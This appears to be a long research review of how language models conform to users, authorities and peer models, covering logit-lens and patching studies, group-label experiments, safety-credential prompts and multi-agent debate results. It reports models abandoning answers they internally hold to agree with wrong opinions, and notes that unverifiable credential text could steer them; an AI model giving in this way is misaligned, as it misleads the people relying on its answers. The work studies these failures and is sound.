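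Most other researchers studying what happens inside a model under social pressure have tracked which answer letter it favours, as Ni and Zou first tried to do. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens on Llama 3.1 8B with and without a user asserting a wrong answer. Without the user's opinion, the model began to favour the correct letter around layers 16 to 19 of 32, but with it the model never strongly preferred that letter.

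In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) make the stronger claim that pressure from an authority erases knowledge. They told models that a physician favoured a wrong answer to a medical question. Without this hint, a probe could read the correct letter from Gemma-2-9B's later layers more than 90% of the time. On questions where the hint changed the model's answer, the same probe was right about 5% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing among four letters.

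A score that far below chance means that the activations now indicate the physician's answer letter. It doesn't show that the model has lost the medical knowledge behind the correct one. Joswin and colleagues give an example in which the model clearly still had that knowledge. Asked to reason through the case of a diabetic patient who had missed his insulin, Gemma-2-9B correctly derived low pH and low bicarbonate with or without the hint, but with the hint it then chose an option that listed high bicarbonate. This resembles Ni and Zou's finding, since the model kept the premise but changed its answer.

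Models seem to differ in whether the correct letter appears at all before they give in. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) found that the signal favouring the correct answer peaked before the last layer and then weakened in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, but found no such peak and decline in Llama-3.1-70B.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, offer an explanation that doesn't require erasure. They copied activations, layer by layer, from a run without a user's opinion into a run with one, to see which layers restored the original answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion began to influence the position where the answer starts around layer 12, but the model didn't begin retrieving its answer until layer 17. The opinion thus changes which answer the model retrieves. The logit lens can't detect the opinion's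 early influence because the opinion isn't yet in a form the model could output.

Chen and colleagues then switched off a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. This removed most of the agreement with wrong opinions and barely reduced accuracy on questions without an opinion. In Mistral and Gemma, the opinion was spread across more heads.

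These experiments all involve one user or one authority. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) had three peers argue for the same wrong answer, and Llama 3.1 8B gave up 75.75% of the answers it had been confident of. They traced the effect to layers 14 to 18 and concluded that peer pressure suppresses features the model uses in normal reasoning instead of activating a separate circuit for agreeing. That fits the very low bridge score that Ni and Zou measured in layers 17 to 23 of Llama when its answer was in view.

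Kumarappan and Mujoo also tested versions of the models that had not yet been trained to be assistants. In 10 of 12 comparisons, these conformed at least as often as the finished versions. Training on human preferences may still affect conformity, but it can't be the only source.

### Hidden premises in a live debate

Ni and Zou also let three copies of each model debate without scripted peers. Only Llama produced enough cases to analyse, with 29 instances that switched from the right answer to a peer's wrong one. Their bridge score was 0.20, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on scripted peers repeating one sentence.

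Instances may keep traces of answers they no longer state, so Ni and Zou tested whether a vote based on those traces would be more accurate than a vote based on stated answers. For each instance, they counted the candidate answer that the J-lens ranked highest. After one round of debate, this vote was less accurate than the vote on stated answers in all four models. In Qwen3.5-4B, for example, it was 71% accurate, compared with 76% for stated answers.

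The hidden vote was more accurate than the stated answers only in later rounds with Qwen3.6-27B. With that model, the accuracy of stated answers fell from 78% to 30% and then recovered to 44%, while the hidden vote's accuracy stayed between 66% and 69%. Of the 648 instances that were right after the first round, 414 switched to an answer that no peer had given and only two adopted a peer's answer, so conformity did not cause the drop. Ni and Zou could not explain it.

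## Peers labelled as the model's own kind

In most of the experiments so far, models had little information about their peers beyond a number, a name or a job title. A developer who runs several instances together may tell each one that the others are AI assistants, or models of the same family. People conform more to groups they belong to, so such a label might by itself make a model more likely to follow its peers' wrong answer.

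The best-known evidence about people comes from *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990), which repeated Asch's experiment with British psychology students. The experimenters introduced the three confederates either as fellow psychology students (an in-group) or as students of ancient history (an out-group). Subjects who answered aloud gave the confederates' wrong answer on 58% of critical trials with the psychology students and on 8% with the history students.

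Other subjects wrote their answers down privately, supposedly because the experimenter needed someone to keep the score sheet. *Abrams et al (1990)*, a teaching page on the experiment, reports that they gave an average of 3.00 conforming answers out of nine (33%) with the in-group and 2.33 (26%) with the out-group. That difference was not significant, so the label mattered mainly when the group could hear the answer. This suggests normative influence, although subjects also reported more uncertainty after hearing the in-group. All four figures are rough, because each condition had only about a dozen students. Bond and Smith describe other mixed results. People in a Japanese experiment conformed much more to friends than to strangers, but another experiment that compared three kinds of relationship didn't find the expected differences.

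### Three ways to label seven peers

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted the experiment to 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a version of Asch's lines drawn as rows of equals signs. Each model first answered each question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked again in a fresh conversation that showed the answers of seven scripted peers, who all chose the same wrong letter and gave no reasons. The conformity rate is the share of these questions on which the model switched to that letter.

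The researchers labelled the groups in three ways:

- Colours: the prompt assigns the model to Group Blue and tells it that the other participants belong to Group Blue or Group Green. It gives the colours no meaning.
- AI and human: the prompt tells the model that some participants are "AI assistants like you" and others are human.
- Model family: the prompt tells a Llama model, for example, that some participants are Llama models like it and others are GPT models.

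Each peer's label then appeared next to its answer. Without any labels, the models conformed 13.3% of the time.

| Labels | In-group majority (%) | Out-group majority (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 16.4 | 4.2 | 12.2 |
| AI and human | 17.4 | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| Model family | 16.4 | 6.9 | 9.5 |
| Average | 16.7 | 7.6 | 9.1 |

Compared with unlabelled peers, an in-group label raised conformity by 3.5 points on average and an out-group label lowered it by 5.6. The rise for a same-family majority was not statistically significant, but only because of Llama-3.2-3B. This model conformed 40.8% of the time without labels, while no other model exceeded 16.9%, and every label made it conform less. When it is excluded, the same-family rise is 4.4 points and clearly significant.

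The same-family difference is highly significant in the last column of the table, which keeps all 12 models. That result therefore doesn't depend on dropping an awkward model after seeing the results, which is a weak basis for a claim. The comparison in that column is also cleaner, because its two prompts differ only in the peers' labels, whereas the unlabelled prompt also lacks the sentence about groups.

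Colours made the most difference, which is hard to explain if models are estimating who is likely to be right, because a participant's colour group, unlike perhaps its model family, is no clue to its accuracy. Swapping the colours changed the rates by less than a point, so the models weren't responding to a particular colour either. They may take an unexplained division into groups as a sign that the groups are expected to answer differently. Soffer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model takes on something like a group identity or merely associates a label with an expected answer.

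The models did not significantly discount a human majority, which they followed about as often as unlabelled peers. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to take people's input seriously may protect human answers from the discount. They also suggest that a model reading about unnamed "participants" in a study may already assume they are human, so the human label would add almost no information.

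They also conclude that group labels affect models much less than they affect people, by comparing the rise from 13.3% to 16.7% with a rise from 32% to 58% in Abrams and colleagues' experiment. However, the 32% is the average over all four conditions, and every subject in them faced either psychologists or historians, so it is not a baseline without groups. The difference between in-group and out-group is a better comparison, since both experiments measured it. It was 50 points for people answering aloud, 7 points for people answering privately and 9 points for the models. The private figure is probably the closer match, because the prompts never told the models that anyone would see their answers. By that comparison, the models were about as sensitive to the label as people were.

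### Allies from the same group and the other group

In Asch's experiment, a single ally cut errors to about a quarter. Soffer and colleagues first tested an ally without labels by having one of the seven peers give the correct answer. This did not reduce average conformity, which was 14.1% compared with 13.3% before. Conformity fell by 0.6 to 3.5 points in the four models with at least 27 billion parameters, but it rose in five smaller models, with a 9.6-point increase in Qwen2.5-7B.

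The larger models conformed less with each additional ally, meaning a peer that gave the correct answer. The smaller ones kept following the wrong answer until the allies nearly equalled or outnumbered the other peers, as if the models were only counting votes. In the two smallest models, conformity was still 25.2% with two allies, then fell to 15.2% with three and 3.5% with four. In Bellina and colleagues' colour task, by contrast, even a small correct minority reduced conformity.

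With group labels, the ally's effect depended on whether it belonged to the same group as the majority:

| Majority | Ally | Conformity, answer only (%) | Conformity, chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group | None | 16.7 | 8.1 |
| In-group | In-group | 16.4 | 7.1 |
| In-group | Out-group | 21.4 | 8.0 |
| Out-group | None | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| Out-group | In-group | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| Out-group | Out-group | 8.3 | 5.3 |

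When six in-group peers were wrong and one out-group peer was right, conformity rose to 21.4%, higher than when no peer gave the correct answer. Soffer and colleagues say the ally amplified the majority's effect, and they say the same of the in-group ally who lowered conformity to an out-group majority from 7.6% to 5.2%. A simpler explanation for both results is that the models became more likely to give their own group's answer when the two answers divided exactly along group lines. This raised conformity when their group was wrong and lowered it when the in-group ally was right. When the ally had the same label as the majority, the answers no longer divided along group lines, and the ally made no significant difference.

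The models had answered all of these questions correctly alone, but an out-group ally who gave the correct answer made them less likely to give it. The effect was largest for colours (6.1 points) and model families (5.2). It was only 2.5 points when a human contradicted six AI assistants, and barely significant even before correcting for the study's many comparisons. That result would matter in practice if it held up. Soffer and colleagues give the example of a person who objects to a code change after several AI reviewers have approved it, while another instance decides which comments to act on.

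### What reasoning removes

Asking the models to explain their reasoning before answering cut conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3% to 6.7%. It also removed most of the group effects. The in-group and out-group averages no longer differed significantly from the unlabelled rate, and an out-group ally no longer increased conformity to an in-group majority. With reasoning, a human who contradicted the AI majority slightly lowered conformity, from 8.1% to 6.9%.

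In Soffer and colleagues' direct comparison, models using chain of thought still followed a wrong in-group majority 8.1% of the time and a wrong out-group majority 5.6% of the time, a significant difference of 2.4 points. This doesn't support their conclusion that, with reasoning, it stops mattering who holds the wrong consensus. The difference was about three points when the labels were colours or model families, and less than one point when they were AI and human. Chain of thought reduced the effect of the label by about three quarters.

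Every majority in the experiment was wrong, and the models had already answered every question correctly. The results therefore can't show whether models also accept more corrections from their own group, or how many corrections they would miss by reasoning first. Qu and colleagues found that chain of thought blocked beneficial revisions nearly as often as harmful ones.

### Safety credentials

Soffer and colleagues then replaced the group labels with claims about safety. In one version, they described peers as either "safety-aligned" or "unaligned" systems. In the other, they described peers as agents that had or hadn't passed a safety audit. The prompt also said that the tested model had the credential, said that it didn't, or left out its status. Models answered without reasoning in both versions, and the table averages the two.

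| What the prompt tells the model about itself | Majority with credential (%) | Same, correct ally without it (%) | Majority without credential (%) | Same, correct ally with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has the credential | 23.5 | 35.8 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Nothing | 19.6 | 28.6 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| It lacks the credential | 18.9 | 23.8 | 11.8 | 7.4 |

The credential had a larger effect than shared group membership. Models without the credential followed a credentialed majority 18.9% of the time and a majority from their own uncredentialed group 11.8% of the time. Group membership still had an effect, since models with the credential followed an uncredentialed majority only 2.9% of the time.

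Some distrust of an "unaligned" system is reasonable, because it might mislead others on purpose. Distrust of an unaudited agent is harder to justify, yet the two versions produced similar results. Neither credential is evidence that a peer can solve a logic puzzle. Each was also only a few words in the prompt that the model couldn't check, so anyone able to write those words could make a wrong majority more influential or a correct objection less so. The highest rate in the study, 35.8%, occurred when credentialed models saw six credentialed peers give a wrong answer and one uncredentialed peer give the right one.

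### Human experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found that models give much more weight to human experts than to other models, which appears to conflict with a preference for AI peers. They gave Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 two-choice questions testing reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. The prompt included a sentence attributing an answer to experts, friends or other language models, such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO". The stated answer was right half the time, regardless of the source.

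When nine experts gave a wrong answer, the models gave the same answer on 36.5% of reading questions, compared with 16.0% when nine language models gave the wrong answer. The figures were 39.0% and 15.5% on reasoning questions, and 63.9% and 38.7% on moral questions. These rates include questions the models would have got wrong anyway. On the reading questions, the models' error rate when answering alone was 10% to 12%, so the other language models added about five points and the experts about 25.

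Friends had about as much influence as other language models, with differences of at most two points. The models therefore favoured experts rather than people in general. Bajaj and Tiganj didn't include a language model described as an expert, so we can't tell from their results whether it matters that the expert is human. Tang and Lin found that calling another assistant a specialist usually made models revise more often, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the claim of expertise.

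In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models rarely changed their own answer, but when they did and the person was an expert, they sided with the person 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the type of question. When the person was a friend, they sided with the person only 28% to 40% of the time and otherwise sided with the language model.

These results conflict with those of Soffer and colleagues less than the two papers' titles suggest. The human peers in *LLMs Trust Their Own* were ordinary participants with no stated expertise, much more like the peers Bajaj and Tiganj labelled as friends than those they labelled as experts. Both studies found that an ordinary person's answer could count for less than another model's when the two disagreed. Their results still differ for unanimous groups. Soffer and colleagues found 5.6 points more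 conformity to AI peers than to human ones, while Bajaj and Tiganj found almost no difference between language models and friends.

One of Bajaj and Tiganj's measurements does agree with Soffer and colleagues. For Llama 3.3 70B, they could read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly. On the reading questions, nine wrong friends multiplied the odds of the wrong answer by about 10, nine wrong language models by about 40 and nine wrong experts by nearly 3,000. A model can therefore give other models more weight than friends without changing its final answer often enough for the preference to show in its answers. Neither study tested a human expert against several AI peers who agreed with each other, so the results don't predict whose answer a model would accept in a review where one specialist is outnumbered.

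### From a label to a real copy

Soffer and colleagues argue that scripting the peers loses little, because a model receives a live peer's answer as text too. That is true when the answer is a single letter with a label next to it. But no model was told that its peers were running from its own weights. Even the family label described them only as, for example, Llama models, which vary widely in size and ability.

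Seven real copies would also have behaved differently. The researchers had each model choose the most likely token at every step, so copies given the same question and instructions would all have repeated the model's own correct answer. Copies can disagree when they sample their answers with some randomness or have read different material. Their mistakes are then more likely to come from misleading material or a shared weakness than from an arbitrary choice of a wrong letter.

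Real copies usually give reasons as well, and a model reacts differently to text it wrote itself, even without a label. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured this with entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If *p* is the probability of each token, then

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*.

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 if the model gives one possible next token a probability of 1, and about 0.69 nats if it gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each.

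Five models each answered the same 20 prompts, then read all the replies. Every model had lower entropy on its own replies than on any other model's. The difference was 0.1 to 0.4 nats among models with around 70 billion parameters, but almost zero among those with about 2 billion. In Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was largest when the text was in the model's own turn, but it also appeared when the text was in a user's message, where peers' answers usually arrive. The version of Llama 3.1 70B without assistant training processed the assistant-trained version's text much like any other model's.

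This can happen without the model recognizing that it wrote the text. Its own words tend to be words it would have predicted, and G. and Lindsey found that artificially lowering an internal measure of surprise also lowered entropy. Explicit recognition seems to work differently. Llama 3.1 70B could often detect when someone else had written the start of its reply, apparently by comparing the text with what it had planned to write. The researchers could reverse its answer by altering what it had stored about the question, and the part of the change responsible for the reversal was unrelated to surprise.

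Asking a model outright whether it wrote a text gives poor results. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models almost never claimed a text as their own, even when they had written it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mixed. Some models did better than chance, but in one set of tests models just chose whichever answer seemed best.

None of these experiments measured conformity, so we can only guess whether a copy's argument is more persuasive than another model's. It may be, because a copy's reasoning should be unusually predictable to the model, and G. and Lindsey cite work in which models acting as judges preferred text they found predictable, whoever had written it. Hiding who wrote each answer would remove the effect of a label but not the effect of predictability. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing a model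 wrong arguments, some written by a copy and some by a different model, and labelling the author of each correctly in only half of the trials.

If the preference for same-family peers carries over to real instances, it is a poor guide to which peers to follow, because models from the same family are likely to share mistakes. This applies to seven GPT models as well as seven Llama models, but the GPT models are less likely to repeat a mistake that the tested Llama model would make itself. Yet the tested models followed the group labelled as GPT less than half as often as the group labelled as their own family.

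## Ten copies of one model in debate

Scripted peers never change their answers, and they give reasons only when an experimenter writes them. In a real team, every peer reacts to the others, and copies of one model are likely to share weaknesses. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small model answer a question separately, read each other's reasoning twice and then vote. The debating teams were no more accurate than teams whose members revised their answers alone, and they processed at least twice as much text. That result is fairly solid, but the study's headline figures overstate how much the copies conformed.

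### Three rounds and two controls

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B on two benchmarks. GSM-Hard consists of school mathematics problems whose original numbers have been replaced with large, unusual ones, so that a model can't rely on remembered answers. MMLU-Hard is a selection of multiple-choice questions on college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, and every other pairing of model and benchmark used 100 questions. They ran each pairing three times.

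In the first round, each copy answered alone, with a short rationale and a confidence from 0 to 100. Their answers could differ because the researchers sampled them with some randomness. In the second and third rounds, each copy saw its own previous answer and the answers, confidence and shortened reasoning of the nine others. The prompt included a warning that the others might be wrong. The team's final answer was the most common one in the third round.

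Two control conditions kept the three rounds and the final vote:

- Revision alone: each copy received the same request to revise, with its own previous answer but nothing from its peers.
- Unrelated reasoning: each copy read its peers' reasoning about other problems. This tests the effect of a longer prompt, although sensible reasoning about another problem could still be of some help.

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

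| Benchmark and model | One copy, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revision alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

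Debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard, but the control in which copies revised alone did slightly better. The first prompt had asked for no more than four lines, so much of the gain may come from further chances to work the problem out. In the first round, at least one of the ten copies had the right answer on 39.7% of the problems. By the third round, this had risen to more than 60% with or without peers, so the copies were finding answers that none of them had at first.

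Debate scored below revision alone in all six rows, though the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. The MMLU-Hard differences are less certain than the reported significance tests suggest. Ministral's gap is ten answers out of 300, and those answers are not independent because they come from 100 questions asked three times each. When Bertalanič and Fortuna made Qwen's sampling more random, its score for revision alone on MMLU-Hard fell from 66.7% to 60.0%, while debate scored 61.7%. Revision's six-point advantage for Qwen in the table may therefore be partly luck.

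They also ran smaller tests with two other models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6% on GSM-Hard after debate and 63.0% after revising alone. Qwen3-8B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, did slightly worse with debate than alone on GSM-Hard (72.0% vs. 73.6%) and slightly better on MMLU-Hard (90.0% vs. 87.0%). Each benchmark had 100 questions, so a three-point difference is about three questions. None of these models is near the frontier, and the strongest models might gain more from each other's reasoning.

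### How the teams lost correct answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways debate fails. Copies adopt the most common answer, they abandon correct reasoning when they read other copies' reasoning, and the vote discards correct answers that some copies still give. The figures reported for each failure need careful interpretation.

The rate of adopting the most common answer reached 85.5%, for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. This rate apparently counts every copy whose answer matches the one most of its peers gave in the previous round, even if the copy already held that answer. In the last round of Qwen3-8B's debates on MMLU-Hard, for example, 97.4% of copies matched their peers in this way, but only 2.2% had changed their answer. When Qwen's copies read reasoning about unrelated four-option questions, 25.4% of them counted as adopting the most common answer in it, about the rate expected by chance.

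The extra agreement among copies after debate, compared with revising alone, is a better sign of conformity. On MMLU-Hard, 90.1% of Qwen's copies gave the team's most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after revision alone. For Llama, the figures were 79.6% and 64.0%. On GSM-Hard, debate raised agreement by 10.5 points for Qwen and 21.1 for Llama. These increases are substantial but far smaller than 85.5%.

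On GSM-Hard, Ministral's copies abandoned a correct answer 70.0% of the time after reading their peers, while the other harmful revision rates ranged from 6.9% to 21.4%. Conformity can't be the main reason, because the copies agreed less after debate (42.3%) than after revising alone (55.2%). They also often had correct answers to copy. In 56 of the 100 cases where the team solved the problem by revising alone but failed after debate, a majority of the debating copies had started out right. Showing the copies unrelated reasoning also left the team 17 points below revision alone, which suggests that much of the damage came from simply having other reasoning in the prompt.

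On the same benchmark, reading peers' responses barely changed Qwen's harmful revision rate, which was 6.9% in debate and 6.2% when it revised alone.

Some apparent reasoning failures can result from replies being cut off. In an earlier run on MMLU-Hard, the researchers limited each reply to 350 tokens. By the last round of debate, 82.2% of Ministral's replies were cut off before stating an answer, and the Ministral team scored 40.7%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 62.0%.

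On GSM-Hard, at least one Ministral copy gave the right answer on 53.0% of problems, but the vote picked it on only 20.7%. This gap of 32.3 points was the largest for any team. Peer pressure is not the only source of such gaps. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was larger for all three models when the copies revised alone than when they debated (for Qwen, 21.0 points alone and 13.7 in debate). If ten copies guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time, so a large gap on multiple-choice questions can mean only that the copies disagreed a lot.

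Comparing the average copy with its team shows the effect of debate more clearly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the last round.

| Benchmark and model | Average copy, debate | Team vote, debate | Average copy, alone | Team vote, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 56.1 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 14.4 | 20.7 | 37.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 36.9 | 39.3 | 32.2 | 41.0 |
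| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 59.9 | 60.7 | 62.2 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 59.0 | 62.0 | 63.5 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 43.8 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 47.7 |

For Qwen on GSM-Hard and Llama on both benchmarks, the average debater was more accurate than the average copy working alone, but the debaters' vote was less accurate than the vote of copies working alone. On GSM-Hard, voting added 7.0 points to Qwen's accuracy when the copies revised their answers alone, but only 2.7 after debate. The copies learned from one another, but their answers also became so similar that voting could no longer correct many of the remaining mistakes.

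### The price of reading nine peers

Debate used between 17,401 and 28,631 tokens per question, 2.2 to 3.4 times as many as revision alone. Nearly all of the extra tokens were read rather than written. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's ten copies wrote about the same amount in both conditions (2,428 and 2,336 tokens) but read 15,812 tokens in debate and 3,060 alone. Providers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes, so the difference in price would be smaller than the difference in tokens.

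A single copy allowed to reason at greater length was sometimes more token-efficient than either kind of team. On MMLU-Hard, one copy of Qwen asked to work carefully and check its answer scored 66.7% with 619 tokens, matching ten copies revising alone and exceeding the debating team by six percentage points. The same approach was much less successful on GSM-Hard, where the single copy scored 43.5% and the debating team 58.8%.

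Showing each copy only two peers instead of nine cut token use in Qwen's debates by more than half, to about 8,000 tokens. Accuracy barely changed, at 59.7% on GSM-Hard and 60.7% on MMLU-Hard. Copies still matched their peers' most common answer 69.4% of the time on GSM-Hard, compared with 73.4% with nine peers, and 77.2% on MMLU-Hard, compared with 85.5%. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that copies conform after very little exposure to peers, but their measure also counts copies that agreed from the start.

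The two-peer result on MMLU-Hard also complicates the explanation that debate fails by making copies too alike. With two peers, the copies agreed with each other about as much as when they revised alone (81.6% and 81.7%), but the team scored six points lower. Either reading peers lowers accuracy in some way other than by increasing agreement, or the 66.7% for revision alone was lucky, as the test with more random sampling suggests.

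### What agreement among copies is worth

Ten identical answers are stronger evidence than one only if the copies can make mistakes independently. In the earlier example of three dissenters, each with 70% accuracy, their answer was about 84% likely to be correct if they erred independently, but only 50% likely if they always made the same mistakes.

Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. Their position is usually expressed as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if a mistake by one copy makes a mistake by another no more likely and 1 if they always err together. Suppose each of *n* copies is right with probability *p*, and every pair has correlation *r*. The share of correct votes then has the variance

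*p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

For independent votes, the part in square brackets is 1 and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) asks how many independent votes would have the same variance as the correlated ones. The answer is the number of effective votes:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten copies with *r* = 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, effective votes, and thirty are worth about 1.9. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which applies the formula to panels of models that judge other models' work, points out that the number of effective votes can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

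This formula concerns the variance of a vote, not the probability that the majority is right, which also depends on how the copies' errors coincide. Two hypothetical groups of ten show how much the pattern of shared errors can matter. In both, each copy is right 70% of the time on two-option questions and *r* is 0.5, so both have 1.8 effective votes.

- In one group, all ten copies repeat a single shared answer half the time and answer independently the other half. When they are unanimous, they are right about 71% of the time.
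- In the other group, the copies always answer independently, but the questions differ in difficulty. Each copy is right about 96% of the time on the easier 60% of questions and 30% of the time on the rest. When they are unanimous, they are right about 97% of the time.

Unanimity in the first group nearly always comes from repeating the shared answer, so it is barely better evidence than one vote. In the second group, ten copies rarely all make the same mistake, even on a hard question. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) uses the first pattern, whatever the chance of sharing an answer, to show that the number of effective votes doesn't determine how a majority behaves. So it would be a mistake to substitute 1.8 for the number of dissenters when calculating how likely they are to be right.

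Even different models share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared the verdicts of nine models from seven families with the majority view of 100 human annotators, and found that the nine were equivalent to about two independent votes. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.52 between the answers of five models, which makes them equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes. This is weaker evidence of shared mistakes, because it measures correlation between answers rather than errors, and five models that were always right would have a correlation of 1.

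The most direct measurements for copies come from a follow-up with teams of up to 30, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026). Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated an effective team size from the spread of the copies' answers. It is 1 if all the copies agree and 2 if they split evenly between two answers. As more copies of Qwen2.5-7B joined the debate, the effective team size levelled off at about 1.2 on multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on GSM-Hard. Thirty copies that revised their answers alone reached about 6 on GSM-Hard.

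A low score on this measure isn't always bad, since a team whose members are all correct also scores 1. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore also measured how much the copies tended to be right and wrong on the same problems. By this second measure, the number of effective votes on GSM-Hard hit a fixed ceiling in every condition, including those without peers. Copies share many errors before they communicate, so keeping them apart preserves some variety in their answers but doesn't make them independent.

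In that study, only mixing different models raised the ceiling on accuracy. In the original experiment, a debating team of five Llama and five Ministral copies scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard, compared with 39.3% and 20.7% for the single-model teams. But mixing can lower accuracy when one of the models is weak. A team of five Qwen and five Llama copies scored 33.7%, compared with 58.8% for Qwen by itself. Each mixed team ran only once, on 100 problems.

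### Voting without debate

Early evidence for debate was encouraging. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had three copies of a ChatGPT model debate for two rounds. On school mathematics problems, a single copy scored 77%, a vote among copies 81% and debate 85%. On arithmetic expressions, the scores were 67.0%, 69.0% and 81.8%. The margins of error overlap on the school problems, but the arithmetic gain is too large to be due to chance.

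Du and colleagues also found debates in which every copy began with a wrong answer but the group ended with the right one, which a vote on the first answers could not have produced. Du and colleagues described the models as "agreeable" and found that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers.

They compared debate with a single copy that reflected on its answer and with a vote among copies that did not revise. Debate combines revision with voting, so it could beat both even if the copies gained nothing from reading each other. A vote among copies that had each revised alone would have tested this, but they did not include one. In *The Cost of Consensus*, debate failed to beat that alternative.

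Voting alone accounts for much of the benefit of debate. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared several forms of debate with a simple vote among five copies on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single copy averaged 72.1% accuracy, the best form of debate 73.8% and the vote 76.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. In most forms of debate, accuracy fell as the number of rounds rose from two to five.

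Most of the vote's advantage with Qwen comes from one simple arithmetic benchmark, where the vote scored 99% and the debate format with the best average scored 76%. Without that benchmark, Qwen averages 73.4% with debate and 73.2% with the vote. For Llama, the vote stays about two points ahead. These results are stronger evidence that debate adds little to a vote than that it does harm. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes one theoretical model in which discussion leaves expected accuracy unchanged and another that gives conditions under which debate beats a vote.

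### An isolated member with the right answer

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Some groups had three copies of one model, and others were mixed. They compared each group's vote on its first answers with its vote after two rounds of debate. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and benchmark, including for all ten groups on a test of common sense.

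Accuracy fell most, from 40.0% to 28.0%, when one Llama instance debated two copies of the weaker Mistral on general-knowledge questions. Debate helped some groups, including one with a copy of each model, which gained 5.6 points on the same questions. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model in the study, changed by less than a point on every benchmark.

Members were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no peer agreed with it, and less likely as more peers did. Similarly, people in Asch's conformity experiments conformed less when they had an ally. But the difficulty of the questions may also contribute to the pattern among models. A question that both peers got wrong is probably hard, so the isolated member may have been unsure of its answer or reached it by luck. Wynn and colleagues had no condition in which members reconsidered without peers, so they couldn't tell how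 many of these answers would have changed anyway.

They also told the models to maximise the payoff they would receive for correct answers. The instruction didn't reliably reduce harmful revisions, and in many cases it increased them. Franzen and Mader's students had conformed less when paid for accuracy, but the students received real francs, while the models were only told about a payoff.

### Better first answers and honest confidence

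Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for debate in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. They argue that ordinary debates lack two things that help human groups: a variety of opening views and a reliable sense of who is sure. They tested a remedy for each with five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B.

To get more variety, they sampled ten answers to each question and started the debate with the set of five that had the most distinct answers. This raised the share of debates in which at least one copy began with the right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. The change helped on most benchmarks but not all. On the full set of MMLU questions, debate with diverse first answers scored 74.3% for Qwen and 68.7% for Llama, each about two points below a simple vote.

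That weakness follows from choosing answers for variety. If nine of the ten sampled answers are right and one is wrong, the wrong one is guaranteed a place in the debate. The correct answer is present more often, but its lead over wrong answers is smaller, so the copies have to be able to recognise it.

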